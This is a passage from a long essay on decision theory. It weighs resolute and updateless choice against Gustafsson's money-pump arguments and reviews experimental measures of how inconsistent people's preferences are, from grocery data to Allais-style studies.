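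Schwarz also describes a case in which choosing a whole plan turns out worse. A closed box contains $100 if a predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to take a second, empty box as well. You can take only the closed box, take both, or toss a coin to decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. You then bet on whether she predicted correctly. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

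If you make the two choices separately, you can take one box and then bet that the predictor was right, for a total of $125. But suppose you use causal decision theory to choose a single plan for both choices. If you settle on the $125 plan, you will expect the box to be full already, so taking both boxes and betting against her would pay $175. But if you settle on that plan, you will expect the box to be empty. The only plan you can settle on without wanting to change it is to toss the coin and bet against her. She then fills the box half the time, and you average only $75.

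Schwarz concludes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that more control is not always better. This is a problem for a causal decision theorist who chooses whole plans, but not for an updateless agent, which takes into account that the predictor responds to its policy. The updateless agent picks the $125 plan and doesn't want to change it.

### Acting against a preference or changing it

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects to resolute choice even when no predictor is involved. He lists six accounts of how an agent might carry out a plan it would otherwise abandon, and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps. The two most important create a dilemma for the player at the switch.

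She might leave the switch at B although she prefers A. But her outcomes are supposed to include everything she cares about, so her preference for A should already reflect how much she cares about keeping plans. If she leaves the switch at B, she does what she considers worse. She could reply that the plan gave her better prospects than she would have had without it. Gustafsson accepts that this was a good reason to make the plan before noon. But once the die has shown 12, she can get a certain $24,000 by abandoning the plan, and she prefers that.

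Or she might change her preference when she makes the plan, so that she really prefers B after the roll. That removes the conflict, but she escapes the money pump by giving up the preference it was meant to discredit. If people can avoid exploitation only by replacing a preference, that suggests the preference was irrational. Gustafsson adds that the original game didn't include the option of changing one's preferences. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost high enough to deter her from taking it.

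Some of the other accounts are meant to avoid the dilemma. On one, an agent who has made a plan can no longer depart from it. But making a plan doesn't physically restrain her, and the player can still reach the switch. On another, she can count "B, having kept to my plan" as a different outcome from B. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about having kept to a plan for its own sake once the reasons for the plan no longer apply, just as it is irrational to care about money one can't recover.

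The second half of the dilemma may be less damaging than it looks, because the player can prefer B during this game and still prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000 whenever someone simply offers her that choice. She would then keep the preference that violates independence, except where it conflicts with an earlier plan. Gustafsson would answer that she has no good reason to treat the two situations differently, since they offer the same prospects, but this answer assumes separability.

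*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay responding to Gustafsson's book, rejects that assumption and argues that the book's whole chain of arguments depends on it. An updateless agent doesn't accept separability, so Gustafsson's case against resolute choice doesn't apply to it. After the die shows 12, the updateless player still ranks policies by the gambles they offered before noon. She therefore still prefers the policy of leaving the switch at B, and neither acts against her preference nor changes it.

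This reply is consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to be updateless. The essay's reason is that agents can succeed in some decision problems only by rejecting separability. The card game and the mugging are plausible examples if we measure success before the draw or the toss. Someone who accepts separability measures it afterwards, and by that measure the agent that pays Omega has lost $100 and gained nothing.

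### One choice, or one moment

The philosopher Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle applies to problems in which an agent makes only one choice. Under this principle, if it is rational to decide in advance to do something on reaching a certain point, it must also be rational to do it when you get there. The idea is that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "The coin has landed tails, so what should I do?" are the same question.

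When the operator rolls the die under a cup, the player sets the switch once. Before the roll, she would say to choose B if the game goes on, because she is considering the whole gamble. If she looks under the cup and sees a 12, she chooses A. Weatherson argues that rules like hers violate his principle, and that Buchak's theory satisfies it only in the special case where it agrees with expected utility.

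He acknowledges that violating the principle doesn't lead to a money pump or a sure loss, and accuses the agent only of inconsistency. His argument is therefore closer to AlexMennen's complaint than to Gustafsson's, and it can apply to Houshalter's agent, which has only one decision to make. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the two questions are different, because the first is about a gamble that includes 66 losing numbers and the second is about what remains when those numbers are no longer possible. Anyone who insists that the losing numbers are irrelevant is assuming separability again.

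The principle also doesn't determine whether you should pay Omega. It rules out planning to pay and then refusing, but you could satisfy it either by paying or by having planned to refuse.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, denies that choices made at different times have to fit together. In his view, the requirements of rationality apply only to a person at a single moment. What you ought to do depends on your present state of mind, and your only options are the decisions you can make now. A series of actions over time isn't one of those options, so the series can't be rational or irrational, even if it works to your disadvantage overall.

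If Hedden is right, losing $60 to the dean doesn't show that the job candidate is irrational. Many people care more about future pain than past pain, and this bias can lead them to act against their own interests over time. Hedden thinks this doesn't make the bias irrational either.

Hedden's view would take away most of the force of money-pump arguments, but it wouldn't establish that people may violate independence. He allows rules about what a person may prefer at one moment, and the independence axiom could be one of them. The player holds both of her conflicting preferences between gambles at the same moment, before noon, so such a rule could apply to her.

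Focusing on a single moment doesn't favour refusing Omega either. A person who cares only about money in the real world should refuse. But someone might also care now about how their policy does in worlds that turned out not to be real, so they could pay without relying on an earlier plan.

### How far back to stand

An updateless agent has to choose a whole policy using the probabilities it had before its latest observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a policy after taking that observation into account doesn't have the desired effect. Once you have seen tails, heads has a probability of zero, so refusing is the better policy by $100. Paying is better only under the probabilities you had before the toss.

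Those probabilities are easy to state for a fair coin. But Omega could base the game on a fact that you could in principle have worked out. The logical version of the puzzle on LessWrong's page uses the 10,000th digit of pi, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. Omega tells you that the digit is even and asks for $100.

The digit was not random, so an agent with unlimited ability to calculate would have known it from the start and would never have expected to gain by paying. An agent that hasn't worked it out might think odd and even equally likely, and would then value a policy of paying at $4,950. The two agents may have the same values and both be updateless, but only the one that hasn't worked out the digit would pay.

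Demski accepted that the choice of how much information to include in the prior is partly subjective. He thought it sensible to refuse to pay if the game depended on the first digit of pi. For the fifth digit, he didn't think we could call either choice simply right or wrong. He expected any agent to make some mistakes while it learned how to reason, and insisted only that it shouldn't go on refusing forever. The poster replied that this seemed to permit refusing if an agent will meet Omega only once.

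In the logical version, thinking can also be harmful. An agent that would refuse once it knew the digit might pay to avoid working it out, just as the sophisticated player would pay not to look under the cup. Demski had become pessimistic about updateless decision theory for agents with limited reasoning ability, though he still thought you should pay Omega.

An agent's history can also determine its standpoint. Suppose a causal decision theorist notices that updateless agents do better and decides to change how it makes decisions. It has a reason to take into account predictions that Omega will make after the change, because the change can affect them, but no reason to treat earlier predictions differently. A comment on *can you control the past* explains that this agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem if Omega made its prediction after the change, and both boxes if Omega made it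 before. According to the comment, such an agent can't fully repair itself because it started with too poor a prior.

Even an agent that was updateless from the beginning would need a very comprehensive prior. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. A mathematical model meets this condition if its prior already contains every possibility. But the contestant whom the host called up from the audience had never thought about the show. She can ask which policy she would have chosen beforehand, but she has to invent the probabilities to answer.

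The answer matters for her even without a predictor, because her best policy was to turn down the certain $3,000 if she thought that offer unlikely and to take it if she thought it likely. Two contestants with the same rule, the same offer and the same information about that offer could act differently because one of them had thought it unlikely before the show. An expected utility maximiser has this problem only when its payoffs depend on what it would do in other scenarios, as they do with Omega.

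### Scoring, supposing and updating

A 2026 sequel to *On The Independence Axiom* argues that debates like this one mix up several questions. One is how to score a lottery. Another is what to suppose when considering an option, such as whether Omega's prediction would change with your policy. A third is how choices made before and after new information should relate, which includes the question of standpoint. A complete theory also needs a rule for revising beliefs. The sequel's main claim is that coherence is a property of the whole set of answers, so the question of whether a way of scoring lotteries is coherent by itself has no definite answer.

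Reducing Omega's prize from $10,000 to $250 shows that the questions are separate. An updateless agent that maximises expected money still pays, because paying is worth ½ × $250 − ½ × $100 = $75. The contestant weights a one-half chance of the prize as one-third, so she values paying at about $17 and would pay too. The player at the switch cares more about certainty and weights the same chance as one-sixth, so she values paying at about −$42 and refuses. All three judge from before the toss and agree about how Omega behaves. They differ only in how they score the gamble.

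The questions are still connected, because each argument for one part of the standard theory takes other parts for granted. Gustafsson's money pump for independence works on an agent that decides afresh at each point, and Good's theorem about free evidence assumes expected utility. An agent that departs from the standard theory in just one way may therefore be vulnerable, and a second departure can protect it. For example, the player who violates independence buys the lock if she decides afresh at each point, but not if she carries out her original plan.

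The protection works in a finite series of choices that the agent can foresee, so it may fail if the operator makes an offer she hadn't planned for. She must also either accept Gustafsson's charge that she acts against her preference or reject separability. In 2025, Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek showed that rules like Buchak's can undermine themselves when an agent uses them to choose which decision rule to follow.

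The sequel is right that calling a violation of independence incoherent isn't very informative until we know how the agent plans and learns. But that can't settle which bundle to adopt, because people who agree about what an agent gives up with each one may still disagree about whether a world that didn't happen should count in the agent's decisions.

The Omega case also weakens one of the main reasons for preferring the standard bundle, which is that obeying the independence axiom was supposed to spare an agent the conflict between its plan and its later preference. An expected utility maximiser that decides afresh on tails will pay $1 for a device it doesn't need. To avoid wasting that dollar, it has to follow a policy that looks worse once it knows which world is real, as the updateless player does. Obeying the axiom still prevents the conflict for an agent that never expects anyone to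 predict its choices, but it isn't enough for an agent that does, and that agent may find a policy that violates the axiom no harder to keep.

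## How much inconsistency is reasonable

An agent either satisfies an axiom or violates it, and a single exception is a violation. But the job candidate could lose everything they own to the dean, while another person's inconsistent preferences might cost them a few cents in a lifetime. Few people would call the two equally irrational. If inconsistency comes in degrees, we need a way to measure it and some idea of how much a sensible person can live with.

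### Measuring inconsistency in money

Economists who study shopping infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, they infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, they infer that she likes the first better. Her purchases are inconsistent if these preferences form a circle in which she likes at least one bundle better than the next. This test shows only whether her purchases are inconsistent. To measure how severe the inconsistency is, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced the money pump index, which is the share of her spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the circle.

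Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 one week, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. In each week she could have bought the other week's bundle for $4. A trader who knew her habits could buy each bundle in the week it costs $4 and sell it to her in the week she pays $5. He would make $2 from her $10 of spending, so her index is 2/10, or 20%.

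In general, suppose she buys bundles x₁ to xₙ at prices p₁ to pₙ, and could each time have afforded the next bundle in the circle. If p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p, the index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ]

Echenique and colleagues applied this formula to two years of supermarket records from 494 households in an American city. Of these, 396 bought inconsistently at least once. But the typical index was only about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 in an average month, and errors in the recorded prices could explain even that. However, their statistical test tends to accept too readily that people are consistent. The index also takes a lot of computation. With 26 observations per household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed in a comment on the paper that calculating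 the mean or median index is impractical for large datasets.

An older measure, from the economist Sydney Afriat, is the smallest cut in the shopper's budgets that would remove the inconsistency. It also gives 20% for the apples and pears, but the two measures can differ widely, because the money pump index adds up every loss around the circle, while Afriat's measure depends only on the smallest loss as a share of the budget. Suppose someone buys bundle A for 10 cents when B costs the same, then B for 10 cents when C costs the same, and then C for $1 when A costs one cent. The money pump index is 99/120, or 82.5%. Afriat's measure is zero, because even the slightest cut in the budget for A would have made B unaffordable and removed the inconsistency.

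Echenique and colleagues treat the trader as fictional. But the sum the trader can extract also measures how far a consumer falls short of maximising a utility function, as Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) prove in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*.

But the formula counts only actual purchases. If the shopper moves away after the first week, her index is zero, even if she would have bought the more expensive bundle in the second. The contestant who appears on one show and makes one choice also scores zero. The index therefore makes the within-world standard a matter of degree but doesn't change the cross-world standard.

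We can construct a counterpart for her by letting the host charge as much as she is willing to pay. By the rule she used earlier to score lotteries, the certain $3,000 is worth $333 more to her than the 80% chance of $4,000, and the long shot she prefers is worth about $16 more than the other. If she has a 20% chance of the offer with the certain prize, a host who charged almost these amounts would collect an average of about $79 per show, though she could have had the same chances of winning without paying anything. The $79 is about 6% of her average winnings of $1,240, so her inconsistency is about as large as a typical household's, although we couldn't detect it from the receipts of her one appearance.

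### Which axioms people break

Shopping records can't show whether people obey the independence axiom, because groceries aren't lotteries. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Quah and his co-authors tested the axioms together. Each of 168 students at two Californian universities made 50 choices. In each round, a computer offered three kinds of ticket at different prices, and the student decided how many of each to buy. One of three equally likely events would then happen, and each ticket paid one token if its event occurred. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the student for it in dollars.

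A student could make a clear mistake in a single round by buying fewer of the cheaper tickets than of the more expensive ones. Swapping the two quantities would have given the same chances of the same winnings for less money. The shopper would have made this mistake in both weeks if her apples and pears had been tickets on the two sides of a coin.

The researchers used Afriat's measure to find how far each student's choices were from meeting three increasingly strict requirements:

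| Requirement | Students who met it exactly | Students who met it after a budget cut of less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The choices fit some utility function over bundles of tickets | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| That function also ranks dominating lotteries higher | 0 | 28.0% |
| The choices fit expected utility | 0 | 16.1% |

To make the choices fit preferences that respect dominance, the researchers had to cut budgets by 12.5% on average. Making the choices fit expected utility as well took only another 2.3%, and 65 of the 168 students needed no further cut. A weak test might also produce this result, so the researchers simulated students who always respected dominance but otherwise chose at random. Only about a fifth of these simulated students came within 10% of expected utility, so the experiment could have detected serious violations of independence.

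It had no long shots, however, because each event had a one-third chance. In an earlier sample of 46 people who faced unequal probabilities, departures from independence were about as serious as the other faults. Dembo and colleagues also cite a review of 81 experiments on Allais's problem, which found that the effect is fragile and most likely to appear when probabilities are small or when payoffs are large but imaginary. The contestant's choices are close to the cases where the effect is strongest, so her pattern may be common on game shows and much rarer when people buy groceries or choose a pension plan.

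These results fit AlexMennen's suspicion that most puzzles about human choice come from framing and circular preferences, not from violations of independence. A theory that drops only independence describes the contestant well, but not most of the students, who broke rules that it keeps.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found one such fault in 1971. A typical pair of their bets offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and an 11/36 chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $1.50). Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $3.50. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3.50, leaving her with no bet and $1.50 less than she started with. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers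 playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The man who defended his answers to the interviewer shows that some people accept being open to a money pump. His reasons concerned how he priced the bets and how he chose between them, and nobody could combine those reasons into a single view of what the bets were worth. The contestant can at least state one rule that produces all her choices.

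### What people change when they see their inconsistencies

A choice that someone would take back on reflection seems less worth defending than one they would repeat. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and then showed them where their answers conflicted.

In the main scenario, a student chose between a safe and a risky portfolio at age 35. The risky one led to one of two further choices at age 50, with equal probability. The researchers presented this problem in seven ways. One showed a later choice by itself, another showed it with the rest of the decision tree in grey, and another combined all the chances into a single gamble. Because the independence axiom is hard to explain to newcomers, they broke it into six simpler rules, each requiring the same choice under two of these presentations.

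When a student's choices conflicted, both appeared on one screen, and the researchers asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could change either choice, both or neither. For circular preferences, the student could rank the options or decline to. The researchers invited some of the students back two to four weeks later to do it all again, and 237 came. The table gives the proportion of possible inconsistencies that these students committed:

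| Inconsistency | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| All six rules together | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Treating a two-stage gamble differently from the equivalent one-stage gamble | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choosing differently after turning down a safe portfolio | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The students revised 46.0% of the pairs of choices that conflicted but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so they weren't just changing their answers whenever someone asked.

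One of the six rules is that people should make the same choice at a point in the tree whether they know they have reached it or don't yet know if they will. The player at the switch breaks this rule when she plans on B before noon and wants A after the die shows 12. By the end, the students broke each rule at most 11% of the time, except the one in the last row. Most of them apparently came to see the player's kind of reversal as a mistake.

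The exception is people who choose differently at 50 because they earlier gave up a safe portfolio, even though it is no longer available. Reflection didn't make this less common. One theory of disappointment and gain predicts that such students would consistently take more risk after giving up the safe option, but Benjamin and colleagues found that about as many took less risk as took more. What might have been seems to matter to a minority, as it does to anyone who rejects separability, but not in the same way to all of them.

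The procedure put some pressure on students to agree with the axioms. They read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another, and Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and" instead. The money was also imaginary. Benjamin and colleagues' review of other experiments suggests that independence gets less support when people hear both sides. In 1974, Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people one argument for the axiom and one against it. People rated the argument against it as more convincing, although most of them had obeyed the axiom in Allais's problem.

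In another experiment in the review, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck let people select axioms as rules that would make choices for them. People selected the axioms about 85% of the time. When a rule they had selected conflicted with a choice they had made, they changed the choice 47% of the time, but only 34% of the time when the rule was independence. So people are more willing to give up circular preferences than the contestant's pattern, and many like the independence axiom in general but want to keep a choice that breaks it.

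### Whether people carry out their plans

Someone who violates independence can avoid money pumps by making a plan, but only if she carries it out. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested whether people judge a choice as part of the whole gamble that led to it. Participants chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Some chose straight away, while others first had to survive a risk of elimination by picking squares on a screen. One group picked one square out of eight, six of which would eliminate them. Another group picked six squares, and only one of the eight would eliminate them. Both groups had a 25% chance of getting through.

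Participants with the contestant's preferences who still thought about the whole gamble would compare a 25% chance of £8 with a 20% chance of £14. They should therefore gamble more often than people who chose straight away. But they might also gamble less often, because people who have just survived six squares in a row may not want to push their luck. The experiment found no evidence of either effect. Participants chose as though the risk they had survived no longer mattered, as separability requires.

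Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, to find at which step people depart from the standard theory. They used real payments to test four principles that together rule out the contestant's pattern, and found that people violate timing independence, roughly the principle that it shouldn't matter whether someone commits to a choice before a chance event or makes it afterwards. *Are Bygones Bygones?* notes that this experiment, like two later ones, found more evidence against other principles than against separability.

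*When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same people several versions of these problems and found that the size of the probabilities strongly affects whether they treat a gamble in stages like the equivalent single gamble. Someone may therefore seem to abandon a plan when in fact they never saw the two gambles as equivalent.

Still, people who commit to one thing beforehand and do another later resemble the naive player at the switch. Houshalter's defence of violating independence relied on an agent that picks a policy and follows it. These experiments give no evidence that people do this unprompted, though the participants who survived the squares hadn't made a plan to keep or break. Advice to violate independence and stick to a policy may be coherent, but a person who violates independence without sticking to a policy would be worse off than one who ignored the advice.

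### Preferences that people make as they go

All these measurements compare people with an agent that has fixed utilities. Armstrong doubted that people have fixed utilities, and thought that someone would have to construct their utility functions for them. He challenged AlexMennen to describe a way of doing this that didn't depend on the options available in the real world. AlexMennen challenged him in turn to describe any way of doing it, even one that did depend on those options. If Armstrong couldn't, then the difficulty didn't come from requiring utilities to be independent of the available options.

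One of Armstrong's answers was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. The program has data only on the problems people happened to face, and its programmers correct whatever looks wrong to them. With other problems or other programmers, it would almost certainly arrive at different utilities. AlexMennen accepted this but pointed out that the result then depends on which choices the program observed, which isn't the same as depending on which outcomes are available.

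The Cornell students' answers give each side some support. When they revised conflicting choices, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, as though they had known all along what they wanted. But 38% of the time they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Their choices in the two sessions agreed 68% of the time before reconsideration and 72% after it. If each student had been uncovering a fixed set of preferences, we might expect a larger increase, although eight rounds of reconsideration may not have been enough.

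Armstrong's point excuses some inconsistency between possible worlds. If the contestant had grown up poor in one world and rich in another, she would value $3,000 differently in each without contradicting herself. AlexMennen, who accepted that different agents have different preferences, could treat the two versions of her as different agents. But the host makes his offer after she has grown up, and her history is the same whichever of the two offers he makes. If she already knows how much she wants the money, a different childhood can't explain why she goes for the smaller prize in one scenario and the larger one in the other.

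She has a better excuse if she doesn't know. Perhaps she has never thought about gambling for thousands of dollars and forms a preference only when the host makes his offer, so her choice contradicts no earlier view. But she can use this excuse only once. After she has thought about both offers, as the students had by their second session, she either has a view about what the prizes are worth or has decided to do without one.

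### Full coherence as an ideal

The strictest standard allows no inconsistency. The contestant fails it, since no utilities explain both of her choices. All 168 students who bought tickets failed it too.

A standard can be correct even if nobody meets it, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic are no reason to change the multiplication table. But if everyone fails, we want to know which failures are worse. Dembo and colleagues suggest one ranking when they discuss how far governments should steer people's choices. They think people who violate only independence deserve more deference than people whose preferences are circular or who choose dominated lotteries, because the former still maximise a utility function of some kind. By this ranking, the contestant's preferences are a minor fault, and failing to notice which of two tickets is cheaper would be a more serious one.

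Removing one fault at a time doesn't always help, either. When the switch started at B, not looking ahead saved the naive player the dollar that the sophisticated player spent on the lock. An agent that can't become fully coherent may therefore do better by keeping two faults that offset each other than by fixing one of them.

### Coherence where its absence costs something

The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a more lenient standard in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). They looked for evidence that people who violate consistency axioms end up poorer, less healthy or less happy, and found little. They concluded that consistency isn't valuable in itself and that people need it only where inconsistency would harm them.

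This approach makes good sense of the grocery data. Most households bought inconsistently, but the amounts at stake were small and no trader was exploiting them. The verdict on the contestant also depends on her circumstances. On the original show, she wastes nothing if there are no fees, and $10 if the host charges them. If she thinks the offer with the certain prize is very unlikely, mixing in the other policy could save her so little that working out how wouldn't be worth the effort.

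But the costs are hard to observe. Suppose half of a large group of contestants follow her policy and pay the fee, while the other half follow the opposite policy for free. Both halves have the same chances of each prize, so the half that pays takes home $10 less on average. Individual winnings vary far more than that, so a researcher who looked only at how much people took home would need more than 400,000 contestants in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers looking for poorer or unhappier people would miss a loss of this kind even if everyone on the show suffered it.

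There is also some evidence that inconsistency can harm people. Dembo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the quality of people's choices in such experiments correlated with their economic circumstances. But that is only a correlation, and it concerns the basic consistency of people's choices more than independence, so it doesn't count against the contestant in particular.

A defender of the cross-world standard would object that harm is the wrong test. Lewis thought that money pumps reveal a fault that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Arkes and his colleagues can ask in return why anyone should care about a fault that never does any harm. But they would need to decide whether paying for chances that were available for free counts as harm when the contestant goes home happy with her $2,990. Their standard is a version of Houshalter's if only losses within the actual world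 count, and AlexMennen's with an exemption for small amounts if losses judged before the show count as well.

### What people would like to do

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler don't think any set of axioms can define rationality. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), they compare rationality with morality. People may believe they should give money to a beggar and also that they should treat equally poor people equally. They can't do both, because they can't give to everyone, so they compromise. Similarly, people want consistent choices and good reasons for their beliefs, but sometimes they can't have both.

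Gilboa and colleagues' main example is a talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who doesn't know what these words mean, or even what subject the talk belongs to, can't give a good reason for assigning any particular probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Savage's axioms require this person's choices to fit some probability, but don't specify which. Gilboa and colleagues think it more rational to admit ignorance than to invent a number, even if admitting it breaks an axiom. The same problem arises for a health official who has to decide on a vaccine that will save some babies and kill others in unknown proportions. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that there may be no perfectly rational decision in such cases, only decisions that are more or less rational than others.

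On this view, a theory of rationality models how people would like to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. Gilboa and Schmeidler elsewhere turn this into a test: a choice is irrational for someone if they would want to change it after hearing an analysis of it, without learning any new facts. The Cornell experiment came close to applying this test, and circular preferences mostly failed it.

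The result for the contestant depends on which analysis she hears. If someone shows her the table of policies, she will surely agree that she shouldn't pay $10 for chances she could have for free. But she can then choose a better policy for the show and keep the preferences that caused the trouble. If someone shows her just the two pairs of options, she may stand by both choices, as many people did in the experiments that gave them arguments for each side. Savage changed his mind about Allais's problem and Allais never did, so by this test the same pair of choices was irrational for Savage and rational for Allais.

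Gilboa and colleagues also supply a defence for the contestant the host calls up without warning. The case against her depends on a prior over his two possible offers, and she has no basis for one. She could adopt 20% and 80% to make her choices consistent across scenarios, but, as with choosing a probability for the cydophines, she would be pretending to know something she doesn't. The defence no longer works if she has watched the show for years and knows how often he makes each offer.

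The test can be too lenient, because someone passes if they don't follow the analysis or are too stubborn to admit a mistake. The man who kept his prices after Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer had explained the trades would count as rational, which is hard to accept if he would keep losing money as long as the trades went on. Still, Gilboa and colleagues treat rationality as a matter of degree, so we can say that he was less rational than someone who saw the problem and changed a price.

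### Axioms for people who want to be steady

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, proposes a standard that depends on what the agent wants. Decision theorists usually treat their subject as a theory of instrumental rationality, or taking the best means to one's ends, and usually assume that those ends are the agent's preferences between complete outcomes or gambles. Thoma argues that money-pump arguments fail on this assumption and seem convincing only because we are thinking of simpler desires. The job candidate, for example, wanted money, and he leaves the dean with the same post and less money. He has therefore served that desire badly, whatever he thinks about each pair of contracts.

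But if these simpler desires are what count, the candidate doesn't have to give up his circular preferences. He can refuse a trade at the crucial moment even though he prefers it, or change his preferences until the dean has left the room. Gustafsson objected to both moves when he criticised resolute choice. But when he complains that an agent shouldn't do what it considers worse, he assumes that success is measured by preferences, and Thoma rejects that assumption.

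According to Thoma, a further desire can rule these moves out, but only some agents have it. They want their dispositions to choose to stay the same over time and across contexts. This desire gives an agent a reason to avoid cyclic preferences and obey separability. For agents without it, instrumental rationality permits more than the standard theory does.

The player at the switch shows why the desire to be steady matters. If she follows her ranking of gambles at every moment, she is steady, but she pays a penny to move the switch to B and another to move it back. If she leaves it at B after the die shows 12, she saves the second penny but isn't steady, because she would take the certain $24,000 if offered the same choice on its own. To be steady without wasting money, she must change her preferences to satisfy independence. If she doesn't care about being steady, she can keep her preferences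 and make an exception for this game.

The contestant is in a similar position. She can have a policy of turning down the certain $3,000 on this show and still accept the same offer from a friend the next day. That would bother her only if she wanted to be someone who treats $3,000 the same way wherever it is offered.

Plenty of people have reason to want this. A trustee who invests other people's savings has to explain her decisions to them, and they need to know what she will do when the market changes. Someone planning a career has to rely on their own later choices. Plans are useful largely because others can count on them, so the desire may be common enough for the axioms to apply to most people most of the time. But Thoma's argument doesn't require the desire to be common, and an agent that makes one decision in each possible world, as Houshalter's does, has no later choices to rely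 on and nobody who needs to predict them. AlexMennen could still point out that this agent pays for chances it could have had for free. On Thoma's account, it could stop paying by choosing a better policy this once, without acquiring a single set of preferences for every world it might have been in.
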